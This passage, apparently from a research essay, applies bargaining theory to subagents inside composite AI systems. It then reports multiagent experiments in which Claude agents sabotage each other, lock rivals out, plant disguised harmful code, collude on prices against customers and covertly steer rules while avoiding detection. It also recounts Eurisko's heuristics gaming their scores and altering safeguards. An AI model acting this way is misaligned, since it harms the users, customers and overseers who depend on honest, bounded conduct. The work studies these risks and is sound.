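Power can also shift without growth, when one party gives another something that will be useful in their next dispute. *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon 1996) models two states that divide a fixed amount of territory. In each period, State A proposes a division, and State B either accepts it or starts a war that eliminates one of them. Each state's odds of winning depend on how much territory it held in the previous period, so if State B gives up territory, it becomes more likely to lose a later war.

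In Fearon's model, State B doesn't fight at once, even though State A can't promise to stop making demands, as long as three conditions hold. The territory must be divisible into pieces of any size, neither state may seek risk, and a small change in territory must change the odds of winning only slightly. State A can then always find a demand too small to be worth a war.

If each state's chance of winning equals its share of the territory, the size of each demand is:

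slice = c × (1 − δ)²

Here c is what a war would cost State B, and δ is the weight that both states put on the next period compared with this one. Suppose a war would cost as much as one period's use of the whole territory, so that c is 1, and let δ be 0.9. State A then takes 1% of the territory per period. If territory had no effect on power, State A could take 10% at once, but no more. Fear of later demands makes State B concede far less at a time, but if the two states start with equal shares, State B still loses everything in fifty periods.

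The final outcome depends mostly on how sharply the odds respond to territory. The table uses Fearon's formulas with the same values of c and δ.

| Change in the odds per extra 1% of territory | State A's final share if it starts with 30% | State A's final share if it starts with 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 70% | 70% |
| 1 point | 100% | 100% |
| 2 points | 10% | 100% |

When territory matters little in a fight, concessions lead to a stable division however much territory each state starts with, but when it matters a lot, an early advantage grows until one side has almost everything. State A does well in the middle row only because it makes all the offers, and Fearon notes that a different bargaining procedure could produce a very different result.

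War can break out if a small concession, such as Fearon's example of strategic ground like the Golan Heights, brings a sudden jump in power. War can also break out if the territory comes only in fixed pieces. In both cases, states that care more about the future are more likely to fight, because they will live longer with the consequences. Garfinkel and Skaperdas argue that in conflict generally, a party that values the future may give up the short-run benefits of settling if a fight would change its position for a long time.

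For a composite AI, the dangerous resources would be those that a subagent either has or lacks, such as administrator access. One such permission might matter more in every later dispute than a large amount of extra compute. If the partner can't veto the permission, the partner might sabotage the experimenter while the two are still about equal.

Two differences limit the comparison. The territory in Fearon's model never grows, so any lesson about acquisitions is an inference. Refusing a demand in his model also means war, whereas the partner in the server example can veto the purchase without losing anything. Dividing that purchase into small steps wouldn't help, because each step would raise the experimenter's fallback by more than it raised the joint value. Fearon conjectures that if both sides must agree to any change, a division that neither would fight over will last. A right of veto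 may therefore protect a weak subagent from gradual elimination but block some useful growth.

### Logrolling and the myths of empire

A composite that decides by majority vote can have the opposite problem. Suppose three subagents each propose a different expansion. Each project gives its sponsor 7 but takes 3 from every subagent, including the sponsor, for a net loss of 2. If the subagents vote on each project separately, each fails two to one. But if two sponsors agree to support each other's projects, both pass. Those two subagents each gain 7 and lose 6, while the third just loses 6.

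The composite ends up with two expansions and a total loss of 4, although no subagent wanted more than one expansion. Political scientists call this exchange of votes logrolling. The deal must be enforceable, because the third subagent could offer to support just one sponsor's project, which would leave both it and that sponsor better off. Binding promises, which would have rescued the server purchase, therefore help to produce the overexpansion here, though a unanimity rule would prevent it.

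Jack Snyder, in *Myths of Empire* (1991), used logrolling to explain why great powers expand until they provoke coalitions against them or take on more than they can sustain. Groups with a strong interest in a particular expansion are easier to organise than the many people who each lose a little from it. These groups form a coalition in which each gets the policy it cares about most and tolerates the others. In Germany before 1914, the navy and heavy industry wanted a battle fleet, which antagonised Britain. The landed aristocracy wanted grain tariffs, which antagonised Russia, and the army had its own offensive war plans. Together, these policies made Germany more enemies than any one of them would have alone.

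The "myths" in Snyder's title are the arguments such coalitions use to win support for expansion, for instance that conquest pays for itself or that one small retreat will bring general collapse. Leaders may come to believe these arguments. Snyder expected the problem to be worst where a few concentrated interests share power. He thought it milder in democracies, where the people who bear the burden of expansion can object, and under a unified leadership that has to consider the total burden.

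In a 1992 review of the book, Fareed Zakaria objected that Snyder underrated international pressure. If competition between states often rewards expansion, a domestic defect isn't needed to explain an ambitious foreign policy. It is also hard to say how much expansion is too much without hindsight.

The voting arithmetic applies quite well to a designed council of AI subagents if its members can trade votes across decisions. The historical part applies less well because a council has no public to persuade, though its members might give the operators misleading reasons for acquiring something. Latent goals inside one network have no votes to exchange, so logrolling seems a poor description of them. An instance with its own tools needs a coalition only if it has to ask the rest of the team for permission.

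### The voracity effect

Logrolling can make a composite take in too much from outside, whereas the damage from a windfall comes from how the parts respond to resources the composite already has. In *Power, Growth, and the Voracity Effect*, Lane and Tornell (1996) asked why resource-rich countries tend to grow more slowly than resource-poor ones, and why many countries grow more slowly after a rise in export prices. They proposed that when institutions are weak and several powerful groups can draw on the same national wealth, a higher return leads the groups to increase their claims by more than the return has risen. They called this the voracity effect.

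Lane and Tornell (1999), in *The Voracity Effect*, developed the idea for an economy where the groups use government taxes and transfers to gain open access to the capital stock. A simplified version shows how it can work. Let each group choose between leaving wealth in the common stock and moving it to a private account with a lower return. A group will leave wealth in the common stock only if the return there, after the other groups have taken their cut, is at least as good as the private one. With n groups, the balance comes when each takes this fraction of the stock per year:

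(common return − private return) / (n − 1)

If the private return is 4%, the results are:

| Groups | Common return | Each group takes | Total taken | Growth of common stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 6% | 12% | −2% |
| 2 | 12% | 8% | 16% | −4% |
| 5 | 10% | 1.5% | 7.5% | 2.5% |
| 5 | 12% | 2% | 10% | 2% |

With two groups, raising the return by two percentage points raises the total taken by four points, so the stock shrinks faster. The effect is weaker with five groups, which agrees with Lane and Tornell's finding that spreading power more widely leads to faster growth. More subagents therefore don't always make a shared asset less safe. On the shared server in the previous section, more users meant more waste because they were crowding each other out in the present, whereas these groups are deciding how much to leave for later.

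A single controller would avoid the race. Tornell and Lane (1994) argued in *Are Windfalls a Curse?* that the effects of a windfall depend on whether one authority or several groups control public finances.

In the 1996 model, the effect occurs only if groups are sufficiently willing to move consumption between periods when returns change. The main objection is to the facts the model was meant to explain. Christa Brunnschweiler and Erwin Bulte argued in 2008 that researchers usually measured a country's dependence on resource exports, which can be high simply because the rest of its economy is weak. When they measured the resources themselves, they found no harm to growth.

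An AI team might behave like these groups if its instances could copy shared compute credits into their own reserves. Doubling the common budget could then lead to more hoarding, and less joint work than the operators expected. But the voracity effect would make the composite seek more from outside only if the subagents responded to each shortage by acquiring more instead of restraining each other. If the operators set each instance's allowance and take back whatever it hasn't used, the instances have little to gain by hoarding.

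### Genes that pull in opposite directions

Outward demand and internal restraint can occur in one organism at once. Mammals inherit two copies of most genes, one from each parent, and usually use both. In genomic imprinting, an offspring uses one parent's copy of a gene and silences the other.

The biologist David Haig explained this as a conflict over how much an offspring takes from its mother. Her later offspring may have different fathers, so a gene inherited from the father benefits less from their survival than one inherited from her. Natural selection should therefore favour paternally expressed genes that take more from the mother and maternally expressed genes that limit how much is taken.

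Two mouse genes fit the prediction well. The paternal copy of Igf2 produces a growth factor, and pups without a working paternal copy weigh about 60% of normal. The maternal copy of Igf2r produces a receptor that sends the growth factor to be destroyed. Pups without the receptor grow considerably larger than normal and usually die around birth. If researchers also disable Igf2, the pups can survive, which suggests that excess growth factor causes the deaths.

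One gene promotes the intake of outside resources, and another destroys the first gene's product. On its own, that destruction would look like sabotage, but it protects both the mother and the pup. Haig's theory isn't the only explanation of imprinting, and most humans use both copies of IGF2R, so the mouse pair is an unusually neat case.

Selection over many generations has given these two genes opposed strategies although neither can plan, so latent goals could conflict even if they can't plan either. For the same thing to happen inside a neural network, training would have to reward its components separately, as selection does with genes from different parents. Ordinary training adjusts all the weights to improve the whole network's score, so a component has no obvious reward for gaining at another's expense. A team whose members each train on their own results would be much more like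 the mouse case.

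## Bargaining rules and property rights that change the incentive

People who build a council or team of AI instances can often choose how its members settle disputes. Under the equal-split formula, half of any gap between two subagents' fallbacks carries over into their shares. Another rule could reduce that fraction, giving the subagents less reason to seek leverage by gathering outside resources or sabotaging each other.

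### How much a rule pays for leverage

Let k measure how strongly a rule responds to the fallbacks:

x1 = S/2 + k × (d1 − d2) / 2

This is the equal-split formula when k is 1, and when k is 0 each subagent gets half of S regardless of the fallbacks. A subagent gains k/2 whether it raises its own fallback by one unit or lowers its rival's by one unit, so reducing k weakens both motives equally and doesn't shift a subagent from one towards the other.

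To see how much waste this can prevent, suppose two subagents can share 200 if they agree. If they don't, they will fight over a pool worth D, and each will win a fraction of it that matches its fraction of the total spending on leverage. Write g1 and g2 for what they spend. Each pays its own bill, and the money may go on servers or on sabotage:

d1 − d2 = D × (g1 − g2) / (g1 + g2)

Each subagent keeps spending until the last unit gains it only one unit in the division. Both reach that point when they spend kD/4. With D at 100, the results are:

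| k | Each spends | Total waste | Each ends up with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 50 | 75 |
| 0.5 | 12.5 | 25 | 87.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

The spending doesn't change who gets what, because each side's spending cancels out the other's. But neither can safely stop alone. If k is 1 and one subagent spends nothing while the other spends 25, the first ends up with 50 instead of 75.

If the money comes from a common budget, each subagent bears only half the cost of its own spending, so it spends twice as much. When k is 1, the waste rises to 100, which is half of everything they had to share.

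A rule can't always ignore fallbacks, though. In this example, nobody can win more than 100 by refusing to agree, so nobody has a reason to reject an even split. If the pool were worth 150, a subagent that expected to win nearly all of it would turn down an offer of 100.

### Three rules for dividing land

*Comparing Bargaining Solutions in the Shadow of Conflict* (Anbarci, Skaperdas and Syropoulos, 2002) compares real bargaining rules in this way. It starts from Article 9 of the Japanese constitution, which renounces the threat or use of force. Governments often condemn threats while arming themselves, but Anbarci and colleagues argue that a norm against threats can save resources when the parties can't make enforceable agreements about how much to arm.

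In one model, two parties dispute a piece of land. Each can turn its human capital into guns or labour, and it combines labour with land to make butter. They choose their guns first and can't change that choice later. If they then fight, the winner takes all the disputed land, and more guns mean a better chance of winning. Each extra unit of land adds less butter than the last, so both parties prefer a certain share of the land to a gamble on all of it. Both can therefore gain from a deal, and they divide the land by a rule that they knew when they chose their guns.

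Labour used to make guns here cannot make butter, so each gun also reduces what the parties can share, unlike the threats in Nash's 1953 model.

The three rules use two reference points. One is the payoff a party expects from fighting. The other is its ideal payoff, the most it could get from a deal its rival would still accept.

- Split-the-surplus gives both parties the same gain over what they would expect from fighting.
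- Equal sacrifice makes both fall short of their ideal payoffs by the same amount.
- The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, named after two game theorists, gives each party the same fraction of the largest gain it could have hoped for.

If the parties start with identical resources, and each rule leads to a single stable level of arming, both do best under equal sacrifice, second best under Kalai–Smorodinsky, and worst under split-the-surplus. Each party gets half the land under every rule, so the difference in how well they do comes entirely from how many guns they make.

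Under split-the-surplus, a gun directly raises its owner's claim, and both parties share its cost because the surplus shrinks. Under equal sacrifice, a gun lowers its owner's ideal payoff, which counts against the owner in the division. The gun helps its owner only indirectly, by limiting the rival's ideal payoff.

A numerical example shows the size of the effect. Suppose each party has 100 units of human capital and no land of its own, and they dispute 100 units of land. A party's butter is the square root of its land times its labour, and its chance of winning a fight is its share of the guns. The table adds Nash's rule.

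| Rule | Guns per party | Butter per party |
|---|---|---|
| Equal sacrifice | 26.8 | 60.5 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 35.0 | 57.0 |
| Nash | 35.4 | 56.9 |
| Split-the-surplus | 45.3 | 52.3 |

With no guns, each would have 70.7 units of butter, so even the best of these rules wastes about a seventh of the possible butter.

The ranking can fail when the parties are very different. In that case a rule affects who gets the land as well as how much they arm, and a party may prefer a wasteful rule that favours it. Anbarci and colleagues found numerically that equal sacrifice stopped being best for both parties only when the differences were substantial. High stakes in the disputed land also helped it remain best for both. Neither of the other two rules was ever best for both parties.

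A more serious limit for composite agents is that the ranking depends on diminishing returns to land. It follows from the rules' definitions that if the parties can pass value to each other at a constant rate, all three rules give the same split as Nash's, with k equal to 1. Designers of a council whose members trade in compute credits would therefore gain nothing by switching among these rules. They would need a rule that deliberately gives the fallbacks less weight, such as one that fixes part of each member's share in advance.

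### The zero point in geometric rationality

Anbarci and colleagues left Nash's rule out of their proof because it was hard to compare with the others analytically. In their simulations, it behaved more like Kalai–Smorodinsky than like either of the other two rules, as it does in the table. Garrabrant's geometric rationality treats a mind as a Nash bargain between its parts, so this result suggests that the parts would have a moderate incentive to waste resources on leverage, provided that they can affect the point from which their gains are measured.

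Suppose a mind chooses between two plans by multiplying its two parts' gains over their fallbacks and picking the plan with the larger product. The first plan gives part A a gain of 3 and part B a gain of 8, while the second gives each a gain of 5. The products are 24 and 25, so the mind picks the second plan. If B then sabotages A's fallback, making it 100 units worse, A's gains become 103 and 105. The products become 824 and 525, and the mind switches to the first plan, which B prefers. The 2-unit difference between the plans for A is now so small relative to A's total gain that it barely affects the choice.

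In Garrabrant's example of a person who divides time between saving the world and playing video games, each part's zero point is getting no time at all, and neither part can change that. A geometric bargain with fixed zero points and fixed weights gives the parts no reason to compete for leverage. But whoever sets the zero points and weights has to decide how much each part deserves without considering its bargaining strength, and the parts would still have reason to influence that decision if they could.

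Equal sacrifice would be the least wasteful of these rules, but unlike Nash's rule, it requires a common scale for comparing one part's sacrifice with another's. It may not be available when nobody can compare the parts' satisfaction.

### Fallbacks that a party would actually use

Another approach keeps fallbacks but ignores the spiteful ones. In *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, Diffractor traces the problem with the CoCo value to one of its assumptions, that gaining options can never hurt the party who gains them.

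Suppose two subagents each want to run a large job on the same server. If only one runs, it gets 60 and the one that waits gets 20. If both wait, each gets 40, and if both run, the server crashes and they get nothing. A subagent that can't wait gets 60, because its rival can see this and will settle for 20. If it could wait, its rival could reasonably ask it to take turns. Extra options can therefore hurt a subagent, and Diffractor drops the assumption that they can't.

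Diffractor's replacement takes the fallback from a correlated equilibrium, where a shared random signal gives each party an instruction and neither would gain by disobeying if the other obeys. For example, a coin toss could decide which subagent runs its job. The subagent told to wait would only crash the server by running, and the one told to run would get less by waiting. If talks fail, the two follow the coin and average 40 each. If they can make 100 by agreeing, they split the extra 20 and get 50 each.

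Under this rule, a threat to crash the server can't serve as a fallback, because a subagent that knew its rival was running a job would rather wait than crash it. The rule is less reliable against threats that a party can carry out without loss to itself, since a party that is indifferent has no reason to disobey an instruction to do harm.

Diffractor points out two large problems. First, a game usually has many correlated equilibria. In the server example, "the first subagent always runs" is also one, with payoffs of 60 and 20, and it leads to a final split of 70 and 30. The opposite arrangement gives 30 and 70, so the rule allows any split between these, and the subagents may fight over which fallback to use. Second, with more than two subagents, somebody has to decide what a group could get without the rest, and that depends on whether the rest cooperate with each other.

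A commenter tentatively raises a third problem. If fallbacks depend on what the parties want, each party has a reason to change its own preferences before talks begin so that it would really choose to do harm. The commenter suggests basing fallbacks on what happened when past talks failed. An operator with records of many failed negotiations could perhaps do this, but a composite that always reaches agreement would produce no such records.

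### The updateless reply

The same commenter draws on updateless decision theory to argue that an agent might sensibly adopt a policy of carrying out spiteful threats. An updateless agent picks the policy that does best across all the situations it might face, then follows it even in situations where doing so leaves the agent worse off. In the server example, it might run its job whatever happens.

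Two agents that reason like this could both run and crash the server. As a defence, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has proposed rejecting unfair offers at random, just often enough that the proposer would do better with a fair one. Suppose a subagent thinks 50 out of 100 is fair, and its rival offers it 40 and keeps 60. If the subagent accepts slightly less than five times in six, the rival can expect slightly less than the 50 it would get from a fair offer.

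A commenter on *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* doubts that this settles the matter. The target wants a policy that ignores the threatener's policy, so that threatening it is pointless, but the threatener has just as good a reason to want a policy that ignores the target's, so that resisting is pointless. Nothing in the theory guarantees that the target can commit first. Updateless reasoning therefore shows that commitments can be valuable to a subagent, but it doesn't rule out threats and may justify them.

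### The ROSE value

Diffractor later proposed another rule, the ROSE value, short for "random-order surplus extraction". The easiest case has one subagent that can only make payments and a partner that chooses between three jobs:

| Job | Partner's payoff | Payer's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| The partner's favourite | 40 | 10 |
| The best joint choice | 30 | 50 |
| A spiteful choice | 35 | −60 |

Under the ROSE value, the payer compensates the partner for giving up its favourite job. It pays 10, plus a token amount, and each ends up with about 40. The spiteful job has no effect on the deal, however much harm it would do. The CoCo value would give the partner 87.5 and leave the payer with a loss of 7.5, and the partner would get even more if the spiteful job were more harmful.

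A simpler rule would take the partner's favourite job as the fallback and split the rest equally, for payoffs of 55 and 25. Diffractor rejects this rule because a tiny change in the partner's tastes can change the fallback and produce a completely different deal. This happens when two jobs are almost equally attractive to the partner but very different for the payer. For this simple case, Diffractor proves that the ROSE value is the only rule that meets five conditions. Three of these conditions are that nothing goes to waste, that each party gets at least what it could secure alone, and that the outcome stays the same if one party gains the power to destroy the other's payoff without harming itself.

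When both subagents can act, the rule imagines that one of them, chosen at random, commits itself first. It extracts as much as it can from a rival that simply looks after its own interests, by paying that rival just enough to cooperate. Write E1 and E2 for the most that each could extract by going first. The average over the two orders is:

x1 = S/2 + (E1 − E2) / 2

This has the same form as the share formula, with extraction in place of fallbacks. Suppose the first subagent gains the power to destroy 1,000 units of its rival's payoff whether or not the rival cooperates. The rival loses the same amount either way, so the inducement it needs to cooperate stays the same and E1 doesn't change.

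Unlike lowering k, the rule treats the two kinds of leverage-seeking differently. In the three-job example, suppose the partner discovers a fourth job that would give it 50 and the payer nothing. The payer must then match 50, so the partner gets 50 and the payer 30. The partner gains the full value of its better alternative, whereas indiscriminate harm gained it nothing. Diffractor doesn't discuss composite agents, but subagents that used this rule would have good reason to improve their own opportunities and much less reason to damage each other's.

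If the subagents can't pay each other, the rule behaves rather like the outside option principle. A subagent's fallback matters only if it limits what the other side could demand. If it doesn't, making it worse has no effect. But without payments there may be several ROSE solutions, and the subagents must choose between them. Diffractor suggests bargaining again over the choice, reasoning that each round should leave less to argue about. Every ROSE solution is still better for both subagents than tossing a coin to decide which one gets its way.

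Conditional threats are a bigger weakness. The proof covers harm that falls on the rival whatever it does, but a subagent might instead threaten harm that falls only if the rival refuses to surrender. This still benefits the threatener under the ROSE value, but in proportion to what it gains from the surrender, not the harm it could do. A threat that would bring its maker 10 and leave the victim 100 worse off is therefore worth at most 10, compared with 55 under the CoCo value. If both sides became expert at conditional threats, Diffractor expects roughly the result of the coin toss. Diffractor has since reported finding a rule that avoids this problem, but much of the work on it remains to be done.

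Another objection is that the ROSE value can leave a producer unable to recover his costs. In the example, Bob has baked a loaf that he can either give to Alice or throw away. Because his best alternative is worth nothing to him, Alice pays only one cent, which doesn't cover the flour. The commenter who raised the case suggested that Bob phone Alice before he bakes. If the ingredients cost $1, Alice can promise $1.01 in advance. If there is only an even chance that she will want bread, she can promise to pay $2.02 if she does.

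That works for bread, but a subagent often has to prepare for joint work before anyone knows what the work will be. If it can't get a promise first, it may prepare less. It would then be turning down something good for the whole because of its effect on the next bargain, as the partner did when it vetoed the server. A rule that resists threats by ignoring sunk costs can discourage useful investment as well as wasteful arming.

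### Whether capable subagents would do neither

Everything so far assumes that the subagents go on bargaining as separate parties. In the first example of this section, they wasted 50 on spending that cancelled out. Two capable subagents could presumably foresee this and agree not to spend. They might also trade whatever each values less, or merge into a single agent that maximises a weighted sum of their goals, which would leave no rival to gain leverage over.

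*Why Not Subagents?*, by John Wentworth and David Lorell, argues for this view most directly. If its pizza contract example generalises, the members of any committee will keep signing such contracts until they act as a single utility maximiser, unless their bargaining breaks down.

Wentworth and Lorell add that members with different beliefs could make bets or sell each other insurance. If circumstances might change, the contract has to specify a policy for responding to news, not just a fixed set of preferences. Arranging such contracts could even be a business, since an outsider who brought the parties together could keep some of the gains.

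A comment on *Why Not Subagents?* disputes the central step, attributing the waste to a short-sighted rule under which a member vetoes any trade that makes it worse off than it is now. On this view, a committee with a better decision rule could avoid the waste without settling all its internal disagreements. If that is right, merging is only one way for subagents to stop wasting resources.

The prospect of a merger also gives subagents something new to compete over. Suppose two subagents expect to bargain ten times, wasting a combined 50 units of resources each time, but can instead merge at the start and settle their weights for good. If the stakes of the merger are ten times as large and the weights depend on each subagent's fallback when they sign, each has reason to spend 250 on leverage beforehand. The total waste is then 500, the same as for ten separate bargains. Merging saves resources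 only if the subagents sign before they have had time to build leverage, or if the terms depend on something other than leverage.

Commitments can cause conflict as well as prevent it. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies catastrophic conflict between AI systems, gives the example of two AIs that can each bind a successor to demand 60% of a resource. If neither can immediately check what the other has done, both may commit to demands that can't both be met.

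The Center's preferred remedy is a class of agreements called safe Pareto improvements, which make every party better off whatever strategies they started with. In one version, the parties bargain as they otherwise would, but if talks fail, they simulate a war and honour the result. In another, an agent gives its successor an extra goal for others to threaten, so that carrying out the threat does less damage to what the agent originally cared about.

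These arrangements are designed to leave bargaining power unchanged, which makes them easier to accept. But they therefore address only the damage from failed talks, not the resources parties put into gaining leverage beforehand. If two sides settle a dispute by simulating a war with the weapons they actually have, each still has a reason to acquire more weapons. The Center also worries that a party might demand more because failure has become less harmful, so it looks for conditions under which demands stay the same.

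These arrangements work only if subagents keep their promises, and Ngo worried in *Coalitional agency* that nothing obvious enforces promises between them. In the pizza contract, for instance, the subagent that loses the random draw and has to give up a veto would prefer to back out.

Some decision theorists hold that a rational agent would keep its promise anyway, because the other party agreed to the deal only after correctly predicting that it would. Ngo answers that this reasoning doesn't fit an AI's relationship with its own past, because the earlier version that made the promise was usually too unsophisticated to predict what its successor would do. The successor's decision therefore couldn't have influenced whether the deal went ahead.

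He hopes instead for self-trust, which relies on symmetry. An agent that breaks its past self's commitments has to expect its future self to break its current ones, so it has reason to build a habit of keeping commitments. This argument seems more convincing for one agent over time than for two rival subagents, because a subagent about to win permanent control doesn't need anyone to trust it later.

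The "neither" view is therefore most plausible where something else enforces the agreement. The code of a designed council can carry out a contract whether or not the members still like it, and an operator can enforce one on a team of instances by controlling permissions. Latent goals inside a single network have no such enforcement, and it is hard to see what would hold them to a bargain apart from the kind of self-trust that Ngo describes.

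### Property rights in two early AI programs

Enforcing property rights is an older answer to the same problem. Two past AI programs, both tiny by current standards, show what can happen with and without it.

Douglas Lenat built Eurisko around 1980 to discover useful rules of thumb, or heuristics, including ones for finding more heuristics. The program stored each concept with a set of labelled slots. The journalist George Johnson describes how it used them to design fleets for the war game Traveller. A slot called Worth held a score of up to 1,000. The energy gun's score started at 500 and dropped to 100 after Eurisko found that ships could easily carry enough armour to resist it. Another slot, My Creator, at first held Lenat's name for every concept, but more and more often it named the heuristic that had produced the concept.

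Lenat reported that one heuristic reached almost the highest possible Worth without doing anything useful. Whenever the program made a valuable discovery, this heuristic added its name to the list of discoverers. He found such tricks hard to prevent, because the heuristics could alter the program's code, including any safeguards he added. He eventually set aside a small part of the code that they could not change.

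One heuristic in Eurisko gained standing inside the program by crediting itself with other heuristics' work, which was possible because no rule determined which heuristic owned a discovery. It brought in nothing from outside. This also wasn't sabotage in the sense used here, because none of the program's heuristics could plan.

Eric Baum designed the Hayek machine, named after the economist Friedrich Hayek, around such rules. *Toward a Model of Intelligence as an Economy of Agents* (Baum, 1999) tested an early version on Blocks World, a puzzle about rearranging stacks of coloured blocks. *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy* (Baum and Durdanovic, 2000) developed the idea further.

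The machine consists of many small programs, each with its own money, that bid in a series of auctions for the whole puzzle. The highest bidder pays the previous owner, makes its moves, keeps any reward for solving the puzzle and then sells the puzzle in the next auction. Programs that lose too much money disappear, while those that make enough produce mutated copies of themselves, which start with some of their parent's money and pay it part of their profits.

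Suppose one program buys a half-solved puzzle for 40, improves it and sells it for 70, earning 30. Another program that buys the same puzzle for 40 and scrambles it may get only 5 for it, losing 35. A saboteur pays for its own damage because every program has to own the puzzle before changing it. Payments between programs create no new money, so the programs together can become richer only through rewards from outside. Baum and Durdanovic conclude that, in the long run, only programs that cooperate to earn those rewards survive.

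The economy started from random code and learned to solve almost all random Blocks World problems with target stacks 200 blocks high. Baum and Durdanovic report that competing methods handled stacks of at most eight blocks. The economy also learned to unscramble about half of a Rubik's cube.

They then tested what happened when they broke the rules. When programs had some way of creating money, they learned to exploit it and left the puzzles unsolved. When money drained out of the system too quickly, the economy collapsed into nearly random programs. In another test, each bidder's chance of winning was proportional to its bid, so an owner could no longer be sure of keeping the puzzle by outbidding everyone else. That version never solved problems of more than six blocks and made no progress on the cube.

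Baum and Durdanovic name Eurisko as a system that did not enforce property rights. They also discuss John Holland's classifier systems, an earlier attempt to run a program as an economy. Many of Holland's rules were active at once and usually shared the reward, so a rule could profit by being active at the right moment even if it made the result worse. Eurisko's heuristic gained its Worth in much the same way.

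The Hayek machine shows that ownership rules can make internal theft and damage unprofitable, at least among programs that can't get around the rules. The rules don't make the programs less ambitious, but they leave outside reward as the only source of profit. That was harmless in this case because the outside world consisted of puzzles, and the only way to earn a reward was to solve them.

A team of AI instances could have similar rules, with an owner for each file and a fixed supply of compute credits. But an instance that can edit the ledger or reassign files could get around those rules, as Eurisko's heuristics could. The rules would protect its teammates only if they were kept where no instance could change them, as Lenat did with a small block of Eurisko's code.

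## Experiments in which AI agents worked against each other

Ownership rules protected the programs in the Hayek machine because none of the programs could change the rules. In 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tried nearly the opposite by having several AI agents work on one machine where each could undo the others' work. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes the results, along with other experiments in which groups of Claude agents interfered with each other.

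### Three agents and one backend

Each run used three instances of the same model. Each instance had its own virtual machine, and all three could reach a fourth machine that held a software backend written in Python. The researchers told each instance to move the backend to a different programming language, so no outcome could satisfy all three instructions. They didn't tell any instance about the other two. The instances had four hours per run, and the researchers did 120 runs for each model.

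With every model, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They began protecting their own work and sabotaging each other. They disabled each other's accounts, ran programs that kept shutting down rival processes, and planted harmful code disguised as another agent's.

Anthropic sorted the episodes into four groups by how they ended. An episode ended by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if they all agreed to stand down or to settle the matter some other way. The remaining episodes never settled. With Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce. With two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most ended by force or never settled. Most episodes with Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 settled within two hours.

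The 98% figure measures only how the episodes ended. Mythos 5 was much better than the older models at ending these conflicts, but the figure doesn't show that it started fewer of them. In some episodes with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent won by force, then reversed what it had done and joined a truce. Anthropic reports that these models often locked the others out before making peace.

Agents that reached a truce had usually worked out that the others were following conflicting instructions and weren't hostile. Many then wrote apologies, removed their harmful code and asked for a person to step in.

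The agents sabotaged each other deliberately. In their written reasoning, they planned how to disguise their programs so that a rival's defences would miss them. One instance of Mythos Preview considered cutting off the others' access, noted that this could harm real colleagues, and weighed that against an endless fight that would leave the software unusable. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 adds some evidence from other tests. The model sometimes took destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, and analyses of its internal workings indicated that it was aware that they were transgressive.

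An agent in this experiment stopped a rival's program because the program was in its way. This resembles the first form of inward leverage-seeking, degrading a rival, but the agent had no agreement whose terms it could improve, at least at first, and the agents had no joint work whose value they could divide. The situation was closer to a contest for a single prize, with easy sabotage and no set penalty, and contest theory predicts a lot of sabotage under those conditions. The agents also had little reason to seek outside resources, because more compute wouldn't have kept a backend in Rust if another agent could replace it with one in TypeScript.

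In some of the Mythos 5 episodes, the agents came closer to bargaining. They agreed to a tournament comparing the languages' performance, and the losers gave up the codebase, though this meant abandoning what their users had asked for. The agent working in Rust looked for criteria that would seem neutral to the others but would probably favour Rust, and warned itself not to be caught choosing them for that reason. It damaged nothing, but its attempt to influence the rule for who kept the codebase is the study's clearest case of an agent seeking leverage over an agreement.

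### A crowded queue, a silent committee and a price floor

In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents managed queues of jobs for a system with limited capacity. When they had no way to coordinate, they set up programs that requested a slot up to 30 times a second. In one run, the system accepted only 117 of 2.4 million requests.

The result resembles the third form of inward conduct, wasting shared assets, but nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that an agent wanted to deprive a rival. Each was trying to get its own jobs through, like the subagents that overused the shared server. Anthropic attributes the result partly to the agents' similarity. Copies of one model tend to make the same choice in the same situation, so a bad idea that might occur to one person in a human team occurs to all of them at once. The same thing happened in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each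 player gains by betraying the other but both do worse if both betray than if both cooperate. Although the agents could talk to each other, they settled on the same strategy and all defected at the same time.

A third experiment seems to be more about hidden information. Groups of four agents had to choose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts known to all four favored the wrong option, while facts known to only one agent favored the right one. A single agent with all the facts almost always chose correctly. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, while groups of the other models did so only 17% to 36% of the time, which is worse than the 50% expected from chance, over 400 episodes per model.

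No agent gained from not sharing these facts. Anthropic compares this to human meetings, where people discuss what everyone already knows and either never mention the deciding fact or drop it once a consensus forms. An overseer who treated every unshared fact as sabotage would wrongly accuse most of these groups. A deliberate saboteur would also be hard to identify among them.

Misleading a rival is less useful if the rival notices easily. Anthropic tested this by giving an agent four sources of information, one of which gave false information at a fixed rate. At higher rates, Mythos 5 still made the right decision about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to about 62%, so a dishonest subagent would have found the Sonnet models much easier to exploit. The researchers had scripted the sources, so the test didn't measure whether an agent would choose to lie.

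In the pricing game, three to eight agents sold the same goods, bought them at the same wholesale price and tried to maximise their own profits. Given a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately, and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. Their intent was plain, since one agent wrote in the first round that a price war "just burns everyone's margin". When the researchers removed every direct channel, the agents still matched each other's prices to the penny by watching a public list. Matching prices is weaker evidence of intent, because a seller might copy a rival's price without planning to collude.

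In the pricing game, the sellers left each other's businesses alone and made more money at their customers' expense. This behavior fits none of the three forms of inward conduct, and it shows that a lack of conflict among agents isn't necessarily good for anyone else.

Some agents avoided conflict by dividing up the work. When Anthropic had swarms of up to 80 agents build a computer game, agents running on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview mostly kept to their own files. This resembled property rights, although nothing recorded or enforced who owned each file. It prevented most clashes, but it also meant the agents hardly worked together. Of the models tested, only Sonnet 5 could share files heavily and still finish most of its changes.

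### Rival shopkeepers

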